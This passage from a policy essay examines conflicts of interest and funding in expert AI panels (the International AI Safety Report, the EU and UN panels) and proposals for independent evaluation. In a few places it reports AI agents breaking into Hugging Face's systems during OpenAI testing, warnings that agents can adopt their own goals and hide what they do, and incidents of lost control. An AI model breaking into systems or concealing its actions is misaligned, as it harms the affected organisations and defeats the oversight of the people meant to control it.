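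The EU rule on employment and contracts also doesn't cover most ties to funders. The members nominated as chair Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the first executive director of a Cambridge research centre that Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, co-founded. The connection is old and public, and seems a poor reason to reject him. But anyone who considers such links disqualifying would find them on the stricter panel too.

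The governments that met at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 started the International AI Safety Report. They nominated an advisory panel, and Britain supplied the secretariat and appointed Yoshua Bengio as chair. He controlled the report's scope and the choice of writers. Governments and companies could comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers had the final say over the text. On paper, this is close to a system in which interested parties can give evidence but can't vote.

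Much therefore depends on the chair. In *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), the blogger Peter Kahl describes a £720,000 contract that the British government awarded without competition in 2025 to Mila, the AI institute Bengio founded, to support the work. The government chose Mila because the writers needed to answer to Bengio. British law required an assessment of conflicts, and the government confirmed that it had made one. When a member of the House of Lords asked for the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only this confirmation.

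Bengio also sits on the EU panel and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. He is on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund awarded a grant of up to £697,756 to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. Ministers said that the board plays no part in choosing grants, but they did not answer when asked what interests its members had declared and whether anyone had stepped aside. Kahl, who does not accuse Bengio of anything, argues that each institution checks its own appointment and none has to consider the appointments together.

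Governments have a good reason to keep choosing Bengio, the world's most cited computer scientist, but the three bodies may share his errors. If all of them conclude that AI agents are getting harder to control, a legislator shouldn't count that as three separate opinions. A simple remedy would be for each body to list the members it shares with the others whenever it cites their work.

### The dispute over the UN panel

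On September 21, 2026, the UN Scientific Panel on AI released its first short brief, about the AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing them. In its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity and warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

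Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the "supposedly independent" panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing.

Public records support the claim that such ties exist. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's funders are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Omidyar Network bought Anthropic shares in 2024. LawZero's early backers included Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy, an early donor to OpenAI.

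The UN asks members to disclose conflicts because it expects some to have them. Kahl writes that the UN assessed the declarations before it nominated anyone, and agreed on measures such as recusal where needed. If so, the UN could acknowledge conflicts and still have followed its own procedure.

But outsiders can't check how well the procedure worked. Tucker and colleagues complained in July that the panel published neither its members' declarations nor the amounts its donors gave. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, has a searchable database of its experts' declarations. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the panel's advice stays impartial because members disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity. That is a lot to expect of disclosure, especially if people who read the advice never see the declarations.

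Secretary-General António Guterres had gone further, telling the members that their assessments would be "independent of any Government, company or institution", according to the United Nations. Four members draw salaries from technology companies, a much closer tie than a grant from a donor who owns shares. The UN had published the members' affiliations months before Ahmed's article.

The brief does not look like a favour to OpenAI. A donor with Anthropic shares might welcome criticism of a rival, but the warning about training methods applies to Anthropic too. Bengio has a more direct interest, because LawZero is trying to build AI that does not act as an agent, and a finding that agents are hard to control helps its case for funding. But he held this view before he founded LawZero, and the other 39 members could have objected to the brief.

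Tucker and colleagues were more worried about the evidence the panel used. The panel's July report criticised companies for assessing their own safety, but relied heavily on test scores from developers or groups close to them. It also gave little sign of where the members disagreed. A panel drawn from every region can share an error by relying on the same evidence, even if most of its members have never taken company money.

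They proposed that the panel publish full declarations, set up a permanent conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules, and pool its donations so that no donor could be linked to a particular piece of work. They also had connections of their own to disclose. Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the article had received Omidyar money.

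### Reducing dependence at the source

These rules all manage existing ties. Governments and companies could also change who pays independent experts and who gives them access to the models.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund. Each frontier company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so a company that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and would rotate them so that none works with the same company for too long.

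An evaluator could then publish a harsh report without losing a client. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. But the AI companies would still decide together whether to keep paying, so an evaluator could fairly safely criticise one company but might lose its funding if it criticised a practice common to all of them.

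Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They suggest starting from the AI Safety Fund, a smaller pool set up in 2023 by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. When Meridian closed in 2025, the Forum took over, giving the companies' own association control of money for independent research.

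A compulsory levy would remove the companies' power to stop paying. In Italy, drug companies must pay 5 per cent of what they spend on promotion to doctors into a public fund. The national medicines agency uses part of the money for independent research and chooses the studies, including drug comparisons that no company would want to pay for.

The EU charges the largest online platforms an annual fee of up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income to fund the Commission's supervision of them. None of the money goes to outside researchers. No legislature seems to have enacted a levy on AI companies to fund independent evaluators.

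With a levy, evaluators would depend on the state for money. A government that disliked their findings could cut the rate or change who hands out the grants. Companies might also keep some influence. Fees from drug companies pay for much of the FDA's work on drugs, and the agency negotiates the terms with them every five years. A law that fixed the rate for a decade and gave the grants to a board whose members serve long terms would make both kinds of pressure harder to apply.

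Public research computing is further along. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing time, data and access to models. The government decides who can use it, but Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that contributed to the pilot, so a professor who applies could still run her experiments on credits donated by a company.

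Britain has bought more of its own computing capacity. Its largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. The same year, California passed a law creating a consortium to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. Machines like these let academics train small models and study open-weight ones without asking a company for access, but they don't help anyone find out what happened inside a company like OpenAI.

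For that, researchers would need a legal right of access. The EU has created one for social media. Under the Digital Services Act, a researcher can apply to a national regulator to see internal data from a very large platform or search engine. She has to show that she is independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the research. If the regulator approves, the company must provide the data or propose another way to meet the request. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

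The AI Act doesn't give outside researchers a similar right. The closest thing is a procedure for the scientific panel. The rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, can ask for information from a company if at least a third of the panel (20 of the 60 members) agrees. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it approves the request, the Commission demands the information, and only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task, normally two, may see it.

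The Commission can also appoint panel members to test a model on its behalf, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission therefore controls both routes, and a professor who isn't on the panel can't use the first. But the company can't choose a friendlier expert or refuse to invite a panel member back.

On October 9, 2026, the EU panel held a special meeting about incidents in which companies had lost control of AI models. Twenty of its members could have asked the AI Office to demand OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face break-in. The UN panel, which had no power to see those records, had published its assessment of the break-in less than three weeks earlier.
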